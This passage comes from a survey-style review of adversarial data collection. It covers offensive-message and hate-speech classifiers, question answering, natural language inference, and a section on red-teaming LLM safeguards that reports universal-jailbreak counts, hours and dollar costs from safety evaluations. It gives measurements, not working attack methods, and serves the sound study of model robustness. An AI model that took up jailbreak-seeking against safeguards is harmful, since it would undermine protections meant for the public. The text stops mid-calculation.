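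*Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) examined cues that point to one option of a multiple-choice question, such as a suggested answer. In models from several families, a small set of attention heads in the middle and late layers carried several kinds of cue. Some of these heads attended to the letter of the suggested option, and others passed its influence on to the answer. The paper argues that the mechanism exists before a language model is trained to be an assistant. The evidence for this is weaker, because in models without that training the researchers measured only where the heads attended and did not patch them one by one.

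## Whether repeated rounds make a model harder to fool

In the most direct sense, a retrained model is more robust if new people who try to fool it succeed less often, or need longer, than they would have with the old model. Accuracy on data from other sources is a separate question. Fooling rates fell over ANLI's rounds, but the limit on attempts and the source texts changed along with the model, so the drop may not mean that the later models were harder to fool.

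Researchers measure this kind of resistance by the fooling rate or by the time people need per success. If an attempt takes $t$ minutes on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time per success is $t/p$. Time per success is the more complete measure because it also accounts for the length of each attempt, and people may respond to a stronger model by making fewer, more careful attempts.

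Both measures depend on the people and the rules as well as the model. Writers who stay for several rounds get better at fooling models, which can hide an improvement in the model. If writers receive a bonus for each success, they earn less against a strong model and may stop trying. The number of attempts also matters. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, a writer with $k$ tries succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Models that detect harmful text pose a further problem because a detector that flags everything never misses anything. Ideally, people from one group would be randomly assigned to attack the old and new models in the same period, without knowing which model they faced.

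### Offensive messages in chat

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to detect offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the model would mark as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process twice. Workers could score up to five points per session and had two tries for each point. The points did not affect their pay, though workers could earn bonuses for good effort.

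In a fourth round, workers had to continue a conversation with an offensive reply. From round 2 on, a message had to fool both the original model and the latest one. This condition made little difference in rounds 2 and 3, when fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest model but not the original.

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got past the models, before checks by other people (%) |
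|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3 |
| 4 (replies in a conversation) | 2.89 | 76.8 |

The formula for repeated tries gives expected scores of 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66 for the first three rounds, close to the actual scores. For round 4 it gives 4.73, far above the actual 2.89, so the two figures for that round probably count different things. Both still show that the model was easier to fool in round 4 than in round 3. The model had been trained only on standalone messages, but in round 4 workers were replying within a conversation and could write messages that were offensive only in context. One worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who loved to read.

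Part of the fall in the first three rounds may have come from the model flagging messages more readily. Of the Wikipedia comments that the original model flagged, 85% were offensive, compared with 71% for the model trained on all three rounds. Workers got no points for making the model flag a harmless message, so these false alarms didn't count against it. But the final model caught 86% of the offensive Wikipedia comments, only slightly more than the original model's 82%, so a general increase in flagging can't explain most of the fall.

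Dinan and colleagues also ran a control that ANLI lacked. They asked workers for 3,000 offensive messages with no model present, and trained models on these in the same way. The table gives F1 for detecting offensive messages, on test sets with nine safe messages for each offensive one. Every model in the table was also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

| Added training messages | Standard test | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
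|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 3,000 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 only (1,000) | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Adversarial, rounds 1–3 (3,000) | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The model trained on round 1 scored zero on round 2 because round 2 contains only messages that fooled it. Round 3 provides the most informative comparison. Workers wrote its messages to fool a later model that shared the round 1 model's training data. The round 1 model had seen none of these messages, but it still scored more than twice as high as the model trained on three times as many standard messages.

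About 18% of the standard messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1% to 3% in the adversarial rounds, where writers relied more on negation and figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass". The control shows that training on adversarial messages prepared models better for stored attacks of the same kind. However, nobody attacked the standard-trained models live, so the fooling rate for a model trained without adversarial messages is unknown.

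### Four rounds of hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used twenty trained annotators instead of crowdworkers and paid them £16 an hour over four months. The annotators tried to make RoBERTa miss hateful text or flag harmless text, so a model could not gain by flagging everything. Each round produced about 10,000 entries, and other annotators checked the labels. The table also gives each model's score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) on the same set of round 4 test entries.

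| Round | Fooling rate, with checked labels (%) | The same model's F1 on round 4 entries | What was new for the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 60.9 | The task itself |
| 2 | 34.3 | 60.9 | A list of known weaknesses to try |
| 3 | 27.8 | 74.8 | Real hateful posts as inspiration |
| 4 | 27.7 | 76.0 | One target group for each writer |

Vidgen and colleagues point out that the writers became more skilled, so the drop in the fooling rate may understate the model's improvement. Running every model on the same entries avoids this problem. The first retraining cut the fooling rate by 20 points but did not raise the score on round 4 entries. It did raise the score on round 2 entries, from 54.4 to 66.1. The model had learned to handle the text people were writing at that stage, but this did not help with the more realistic text they wrote later.

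The next retraining lowered the fooling rate by only 6.5 points but raised the score on round 4 entries by 14. The last retraining changed little on either measure, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the final model because people wrote the round 4 entries to fool it. That model's training data contained a hundred copies of the round 2 data and one copy of the round 3 data, so the newest examples made up less than 1% of the total. Vidgen and colleagues chose these proportions because they worked best on development data.

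The four fooling rates are hard to compare for other reasons too. From round 2 on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the label of an existing entry, and the writers made them without seeing the model's response. The reported average of 36.6% over all rounds can be reproduced only by including these edits, so the later rates combine them with live attempts, while the round 1 rate covers live attempts alone. After round 2, the researchers also banned fill-in-the-blank sentences, which some writers had used to raise their success rate. Agreement on the labels fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so more of the later "errors" may be matters of opinion.

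On HateCheck, a separate set of test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Some of this gain may come from the list of weaknesses in round 2, which included much of what HateCheck tests.

### A randomised trial with question answering

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) made the best-controlled comparison in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*. They wanted to extend the 30,000 adversarial training questions from "Beat the AI" without paying for new ones, so they trained a text generator to write similar questions.

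1. One model marks phrases in a Wikipedia passage that could be answers.
2. The generator, trained on the adversarial questions and 10,000 ordinary ones, writes a question for each phrase.
3. Six question-answering models try the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is.
4. If fewer do, but at least two agree on some answer, that becomes the new label. Otherwise the program discards the question.

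This produced about 315,000 questions on SQuAD passages and another 1.5 million on other passages. The researchers then compared four versions of RoBERTa trained on different data. They assigned each crowdworker to one version at random without revealing which one. Workers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each one that fooled the model and passed an expert's check. No one could write more than 50 questions.

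A few prolific writers could still dominate a simple average, so the main measure gives each of the $n$ writers equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{verified errors for writer } i}{\text{questions by writer } i}$$

The last column of the table shows the average time per question divided by the simple fooling rate over all questions (21.4%, 15.5%, 6.7% and 9.2%).

| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on stored questions written against RoBERTa | Verified fooling rate, averaged over writers (%) | Time per question (s) | Time per verified success (min) |
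|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7 | 97.4 | 7.6 |
| The same, plus human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6 | 95.9 | 10.3 |
| The same, plus synthetic questions on SQuAD passages | 58.0 | 8.8 | 112.6 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus synthetic questions on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3 | 85.2 | 15.4 |

The human adversarial questions doubled the score on the stored test but lowered the live fooling rate by only three points. With 33 writers on one model and 40 on the other, a difference that small could easily be due to which writers got which model. The synthetic questions halved the fooling rate, though they added only five points on the stored test. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues suggest that stored tests may underestimate gains in robustness. That fits the synthetic data, but the stored test seems to have overestimated the gain from the human data.

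Pay was not quite equal in practice because writers facing the strongest model earned fewer bonuses. But they spent longer on each question than any other group, so there is no sign that they gave up. It is less clear why adding 1.5 million more synthetic questions made the model easier to fool, though that difference may also be chance.

### Searching for a failure that should never happen

The aim of all these experiments was to make errors rarer. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is about settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, the researchers had a language model continue stories by one sentence and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. People then looked for injuries the classifier missed.

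Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier three times: on examples that contractors wrote unaided, on GPT-3's paraphrases of those, and on examples that contractors wrote with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The training set stayed the same size because adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones.

In the main comparison, each contractor worked with a randomly chosen classifier each day without being told which it was. Other contractors confirmed that each successful text involved an injury. Training doubled the time contractors needed per success. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals, from a smaller experiment that also included attacks without the tool.

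| | Before adversarial training (min) | After all three stages (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

This is good evidence that the classifier became harder to fool. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations both before and after adversarial training (25.5% and 24.5%), so the false-alarm problem in Dinan and colleagues' experiment does not arise. But most of the gain disappears if the attackers also improve. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes an unaided contractor needed at the start.

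Texts that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the training had left some old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. The final classifier's failures did seem milder. In a sample of ten texts per classifier, the worst one to fool the original revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst one to fool the final version only implied that a character's father had died. One researcher rated the texts without knowing which classifier each had fooled.

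However, these failures were mild partly because of who was attacking. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different tactics, they found more blatant injuries that the final classifier missed. A longer time per success shows resistance only to the attacks that particular people tried in the time they had.

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training increased resistance to attacks like those it used but did not eliminate failures. They attribute much of the system's reliability to the strict threshold for accepting a sentence. On ordinary story continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, too few to show whether training had helped. They also list "a high degree of worst-case reliability" among their findings, which is hard to accept when one contractor, at 26 minutes per success, could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

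### Safeguards on current language models

Most measurements of this kind from 2025 and 2026 test the safeguards that stop language models from helping with weapons or other serious harm. Testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on most of a set of harmful requests. Developers study successful attacks and revise the safeguards, but they usually change the design as well as the training data, so the results don't show the effect of retraining alone.

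*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared successive safeguards at Anthropic. It counted a weakness as serious if one method drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. People found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to a redesigned one. The rate per query roughly halved, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time even if both were equally hard to beat.

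The hours people reported also suggest that the redesigned system was harder to fool. Four methods worked on all eight questions with the older system, and they took an average of 27 hours. Only one method worked on all eight with the redesigned system, and it took 100 hours. The two systems protected different language models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

A cheaper version had about the same rate of serious weaknesses as the redesigned one. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cheaper version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result was therefore too optimistic about how well this version would resist outside attackers.

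Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. If successes came at random at a constant rate, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 570 hours. That limit applies only to similar testers using similar methods. The number of hours can also be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimated the total effort in an earlier test of Anthropic's safeguards at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

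The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a much larger change. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than seven hours in the other. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of protection and faster repair of known weaknesses, but it still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

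General ability did little to protect these models. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Ordinary SQuAD scores had predicted resistance to AddSent much better.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI used automated attacks instead of people and measured effort in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it cost $58 to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every area tested, for Grok 4.5. The same toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

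## Whether adversarially collected training data helps on other questions

Most people who ask a model a question are not trying to fool it, so robustness also means accuracy on examples that nobody wrote to fool the model, especially on out-of-domain data. Collecting training data adversarially could improve this accuracy by pushing people toward questions that ordinary writers never think of. It could also reduce accuracy, because a training set full of trick questions poorly represents what people usually ask.

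"Beat the AI" found hints of both effects. Compared with training on ordinary questions from SQuAD, training on questions written against BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on real search queries, and training on questions written against RoBERTa lowered it slightly. But workers had written the SQuAD questions four years earlier under different rules, so the presence of a model was not the only difference between the datasets.

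### A randomised comparison

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed the other differences by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA, and one wrote with no model present. All three wrote five questions per passage, drawing on the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents per passage, and those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question on which it scored below 40% F1. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced roughly 50,000 questions per group.

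In adversarial collection, people try to fool a model and sometimes succeed. The researchers also drew three training sets of equal size to separate the effect of trying from the effect of succeeding.

1. Find the passages on which at least one question fooled BERT, and count the fooling questions for each. Call that number $k$.
2. Put those $k$ questions into the first set.
3. For the second set, draw $k$ of the five questions that the same group wrote on the passage, whether or not they fooled BERT.
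4. For the third set, draw $k$ of the five questions that the standard group wrote on the passage.

The three sets have about 11,300 training questions each and cover the same passages in the same proportions. If two questions about a passage fooled BERT, each set includes two questions about that passage. The ELECTRA group's work produced three more sets of about 14,600 questions each.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on every set, ten times each. The table shows RoBERTa's results when trained on the sets based on BERT. The last column is an unweighted average over the twelve datasets in the MRQA collection, which include questions about biomedical research, news stories, school textbooks and film plots.

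| RoBERTa's training questions | F1 on new questions that fooled BERT | F1 on a new sample of adversarial questions | F1 on new standard questions | F1 on "Beat the AI" questions written against RoBERTa | Exact match, twelve MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 |
| Sample of all adversarial questions | 69.8 | 85.3 | 87.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |
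| Standard | 65.3 | 83.6 | 88.9 | 23.4 | 43.9 |

In the first three columns, each training set gave the best results on new questions of its own kind. Adversarial training data also raised scores by eight or nine points on adversarial questions that other people had written a year earlier. On the MRQA datasets, standard data gave the best results.

BERT's scores fell more than RoBERTa's. Its exact-match scores were higher after training on standard questions than on fooling questions for all twelve MRQA datasets, and Kaushik and colleagues count nine of these differences as statistically significant. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, BERT scored 35.1 after training on standard questions, 30.3 after training on the adversarial sample and 23.5 after training on fooling questions. Unstable training may explain some of this drop, since BERT's BioASQ score had a standard deviation across runs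 of six points with fooling questions and two with standard ones. RoBERTa's scores varied much less between runs, so its smaller losses are better evidence of the training data's effect.

DROP was the main exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on standard questions, 34.1 after training on the fooling questions and 38.1 after training on the adversarial sample. DROP's question writers had also worked against a model, so it is another adversarial test. The adversarial sample also had more questions that required numerical reasoning, as DROP does (18%, compared with 11% of the fooling questions and 7% of the standard ones). Without DROP, the average lead of standard data over the adversarial sample doubles from 1.3 points to 2.6.

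The gaps narrowed when the researchers added the 23,100 existing questions on which they had trained the models in the loop. BERT's average deficit on MRQA fell from 9.8 points to 6.1 with the fooling questions, and from 3.0 to 1.8 with the adversarial sample. RoBERTa's deficit with the adversarial sample was then 0.7 points. But RoBERTa still did worse with the 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT than with no extra questions. It averaged 46.6 when trained on the existing questions alone, 47.7 with standard questions added, and 42.2 with the fooling questions added.

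The training sets collected against ELECTRA ranked in the same order, with smaller differences. RoBERTa averaged 45.6 when trained on the standard questions, 45.0 on the adversarial sample and 43.4 on the fooling questions.

### Why the fooling questions were poor training data

RoBERTa scored 1.3 points lower when trained on questions written to fool BERT, and another 4.6 points lower when trained only on those that did fool it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process may matter more than whether it succeeds. They do not establish why training on only the successful questions gave worse results, but their data suggest two reasons.

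The fooling questions cover a narrower range. BERT was evidently good at finding dates, and writers who noticed this had no reason to keep asking for them. Of the 1,130 development questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the standard set, 103 in the adversarial sample, and 50 in the fooling set. A model trained on the fooling questions therefore gets little practice with "when" questions, which are common elsewhere.

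Questions that fool the model probably also contain more mistakes. If a writer highlights the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the program counts the question as fooling the model. If 5% of all questions were mislabelled this way, and a quarter of all questions were counted as fooling the model, a fifth of the fooling questions would be mislabelled. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions in this study, although the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who failed too many checks. The remaining fooling questions included "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which has no single good answer.

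This result conflicts less than it appears to with ANLI's finding that confirmed model errors were much better training data than unverified examples. ANLI's tests contain only confirmed errors, so the better training set had gone through the same selection as the test. RoBERTa's scores in the table follow the same pattern, since training on the fooling questions gave the best result on new fooling questions. Verifiers had also confirmed every error in ANLI's better training set, which removes many of the bad labels. ANLI's comparison supports the claim that confirmed errors are the best training data for more examples of the same kind. Neither study compared a model trained only on confirmed errors with a standard-trained model on ordinary questions.

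### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and their models in the loop never changed. The case for adversarial collection rests partly on repetition: once a model has learned from one set of tricks, writers have to find others, and over many rounds the data should cover most of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested this over twenty rounds. (Wallace had also led the Quizbowl experiment.)

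Twenty rounds on the scale of ANLI would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used only ten premises. All were paragraphs from out-of-copyright books, including a life of the physicist Michael Faraday and an account of yellow fever experiments. Writers wrote hypotheses that either followed from a paragraph or did not, with no separate neutral label. Three groups worked in parallel.

- The first group wrote with no model present.
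- The second wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- The third started with the same RoBERTa model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and a round took about a day. Writers who worked against a model earned a bonus when they fooled it and other workers confirmed the label. In all three groups, a hypothesis was kept only if three out of three or four out of five checkers agreed on its label.

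The test set had 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of them and five other specialists wrote the rest, without a model in the loop. The researchers then dropped 21 that too many crowdworkers mislabelled. Individual workers labelled 93.2% of the remaining 979 correctly.

Standard data gave the best model over the first four rounds, but that model's accuracy soon levelled off. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on the fixed model's data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The standard set was the largest after label checks, so the advantage of the adversarial data did not come from having more examples.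 Even with about 700 training examples per paragraph, the best model was almost nine points below human accuracy.

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different pre-trained network, on all twenty rounds to see whether the data suited only RoBERTa. The table shows ALBERT's results and measurements of the data. The researchers reduced the three sets to equal size before measuring them.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
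|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with confirmed labels | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| ALBERT's test accuracy after training (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity of each example to its nearest neighbour | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
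| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailments among hypotheses with over 90% word overlap (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

ALBERT started at 69.1%, so any of the three sets helped it a great deal. It made 16% fewer errors with the third group's data than with standard data, a smaller advantage than RoBERTa's 26%. Some of the benefit was apparently specific to the kind of model the writers had tried to fool.

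Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to examples that were more varied, more complex and had fewer artifacts. The evidence for complexity is the clearest, because hypotheses in the third group grew more complex over the rounds while those in the other two groups did not. The evidence for variety is weaker. The third group's hypotheses contained about 8% more different words than the standard ones, but they were also 20% longer, and longer texts would be expected to contain more different words. The lower similarity between examples is better evidence of variety.

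The hypothesis-only scores are hard to interpret because every training and validation example concerned one of ten paragraphs. A model trained on hundreds of statements about Faraday's family, including one that his mother was called Margaret, can learn what the paragraph says without reading it. Some of the hypothesis-only accuracy may reflect such knowledge. The share of entailments among high-overlap hypotheses does not have this problem, and it fell from 54.2% to 47.3%.

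Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial data the better value, since more standard data was adding little by the end. But twenty adversarial rounds cost about as much as forty standard ones, and they collected only twenty standard rounds, so their claim assumes that the standard model's accuracy would have stayed flat over another twenty.

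The test may also have favoured the adversarial data somewhat. The test writers aimed for difficult examples and loosely followed a list of inference types from the analysis of ANLI, so their examples resemble adversarially written ones more than an ordinary sample of hypotheses would.

The final models from all three groups scored about the same on two tests unrelated to the ten paragraphs: HANS, which tests for word-overlap errors, and the mismatched part of MultiNLI. Their scores were also about the same as those of the RoBERTa model they had started from. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing had improved RoBERTa's performance on the ten paragraphs without measurably improving its inference on either test.

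### How far the two experiments agree

The headline results appear to conflict, but the experiments asked different things of the data.

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding an answer in a passage | Judging whether a hypothesis follows |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages in training | About 3,400 (BERT sets) | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
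| Examples checked by other people | About a fifth | All |
| Main test | Other datasets | New hypotheses about the training passages |

Wallace and colleagues suggest that many rounds of adversarial data collection can overcome the limits of a single round. Their results support this only for passages that the model has trained on. On other datasets, they found no advantage for adversarial data, and Kaushik and colleagues found a disadvantage. Most of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from differences in what they tested.

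The number of rounds may also matter less than it seems. Even data written against the unchanging model beat standard data by round 20, so updating the model helped but was not essential. The total amount of data cannot explain the difference either, since Kaushik and colleagues' smaller sets were already larger than any in the twenty-round experiment. The number of examples per passage is a more likely factor. Ordinary writers start to repeat themselves once they have made the obvious statements about a paragraph, while writers working against a model have a reason to look further because obvious statements do not fool it. With three questions per passage, even ordinary writers have not run out of things to ask. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of examples per passage.

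*Models in the Loop* presents a more serious conflict. It also assigned workers at random, used question answering and ran one round. Yet in the two settings without a writing assistant, training on adversarial data gave higher scores than training on standard data on all twelve MRQA datasets, by 6.8 F1 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on SQuAD to 20.1 on SearchQA, which uses trivia questions. SearchQA and DROP accounted for over 40% of the total gain, but the average gain on the other ten datasets was still 4.7 points.

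The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because all sixteen of the study's adversarial settings scored higher on MRQA (54.5 to 58.8) than any of its four standard ones (52.0 to 54.3).

How the researchers chose their questions could explain part of the disagreement. In *Models in the Loop*, other people had checked every question, and only about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions had fooled the model. This training set therefore avoided both of the likely problems with Kaushik and colleagues' fooling questions. The choice of questions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Kaushik and colleagues' mixed adversarial sample also did slightly worse than standard data.

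The amount of data may also matter, since *Models in the Loop* notes that adversarial data tends to help most when there is little of it. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the advantage of adversarial data on MRQA fell from 6.8 points to 4.0. The passages were also longer than Kaushik and colleagues' 100 words, which gives writers more material for difficult questions. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

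Adding adversarial data to a large ordinary dataset has had better results. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* added the 30,000 "Beat the AI" questions to SQuAD's 87,599. RoBERTa's average F1 on six MRQA datasets rose from 60.9 to 64.2, with half of the gain coming from Natural Questions. Also adding machine-written adversarial questions improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The researchers did not train a model on the same number of extra ordinary questions in either case, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

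### Hard examples for large language models

Recent studies seldom repeat these experiments with human writers. More often, researchers select examples from existing data that are hard for a model, which tests a similar idea at much lower cost. This shows whether the examples a model gets wrong make good training data, but not what people would have written in response to the model.

The closest parallel is in natural language inference. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 10,000 SNLI examples. They then replaced up to 500 examples of each label with others from SNLI, chosen by various methods, and fine-tuned the model again. One researcher checked 50 of the new examples from each method for wrong labels. The hard tests in the table are the three rounds of ANLI and three other datasets, and the easier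 tests include MultiNLI.

| Replacement examples | Wrong labels in the sample (%) | Average accuracy, hard tests (%) | Average accuracy, easier tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Ones the model got wrong | 54 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Ones the model rated as difficult | 16 | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Ones the model was least certain about | 24 | 61.1 | 80.3 |

One researcher judged that more than half of the sampled examples the model got "wrong" were mislabelled. Adding these examples to the training data did not help. This supports the suspicion that label errors spoiled Kaushik and colleagues' fooling questions, and it explains why confirming the labels mattered so much in ANLI.

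Examples the model was uncertain about worked better, and the improvement on the hard tests was statistically significant once the researchers had repeated the training twenty times. Most of the improvement came from one dataset about causes and effects, on which accuracy rose by 7.5 points. On the three rounds of ANLI, the average gain was about 0.6 points.

Fine-tuning itself had a larger effect than the choice of examples. GPT-4o mini scored 64.8% on the hard tests before any fine-tuning, higher than after training on any of these selections. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9% with fine-tuning. BERT could not do the task at all without labelled examples, so the question was which dataset to train it on. A large language model can already do the task, and Stacey and colleagues show that training it on one narrow dataset can lower its accuracy on other data by more than a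 better choice of examples restores.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, asked more generally whether training on hard questions helps with easy ones, and the reverse. Earlier studies had reached contradictory answers, partly because they measured difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues estimated it from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

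$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The researchers estimated both from the results and sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

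Training usually helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and less as the difference in difficulty grew. On one collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions became worse at the easy ones. This matches Kaushik and colleagues' table, where each training set was best for its own kind of test. Each group had only about 75 to 1,200 questions, so the results may not hold for large training sets.

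Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. On most benchmarks, standard measures of difficulty such as school grade correlated little or not at all with their difficulty estimates. Selecting questions by human difficulty is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on a model, which is one argument for having a model in the loop.

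The damage from hard examples seems to depend on whether they replace ordinary examples or are added to them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on only the hard pictures from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 7.08% on ImageNet but fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, sculptures and other art. Fine-tuning on pictures of medium difficulty gave strong gains on ImageNet without a loss on ImageNet-R. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) kept the whole training set and repeated the hard examples, which made up about 38% of it. This gave better results than repeating the same number of random examples, while repeating easy ones made the model worse.

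In reinforcement learning, problems can also be too hard to learn from. Reasoning models often train by attempting a problem several times and learning from the differences between successful and failed attempts, so they learn nothing from a problem they fail every time. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that the hardest problems in GSM8K were the most useful for training Qwen3-4B. Its evidence outside GSM8K is weak. On a 15-question competition exam, the model trained on hard problems scored 40.0% and the one trained on easy problems scored 33.3%, a difference of one question.

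*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) got the opposite result with a smaller model and harder problems. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Leaving levels 4 and 5 out of the training data raised its accuracy on level 4 from 24.9% to 29.0%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave lower accuracy than training on the full set, so shorter training does not explain the gain. Many of the MATH problems were probably too hard for this model, whereas the first model could probably manage even the hardest GSM8K problems.

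Varied training data also helped in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's judgements of its answers. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

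## Whether adversarially collected tests measure ability fairly

Researchers use adversarial datasets to test and compare models as well as to train them. Test scores are easy to misread because the items are ones that a particular model got wrong. This selection has two effects, and simple arithmetic shows how large they can be.

### Testing a model on its own errors

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both answer 100 of the same questions incorrectly. A researcher makes a new test from A's 200 errors. A scores 0% on it, while B misses the 100 shared questions but answers the other 100 correctly, so it scores 50%. The two models are equally accurate on the original questions, and A would have scored higher on a test made from B's errors.

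Leaving model A out of the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because any other model's score on this test still depends only on how many errors it shares with A.

| Model | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Score on the test of A's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 850 | 120 | 40 |
| D | 750 | 80 | 60 |

C is 10 points more accurate than D on the full set but scores 20 points lower on the test, because it shares more errors with A.

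Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also distorts measures of its calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. If a researcher builds a test from only the 10% it got wrong, the same model will look badly overconfident, because it will assign 90% confidence to every answer and get them all wrong.

### Wrong labels among the apparent errors

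The second effect comes from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that a model gives the true answer to 90% of questions, whether or not the label is right. Two kinds of question will then appear to fool it:

- The label is right and the model is wrong: $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$.
- The label is wrong and the model is right: $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$.

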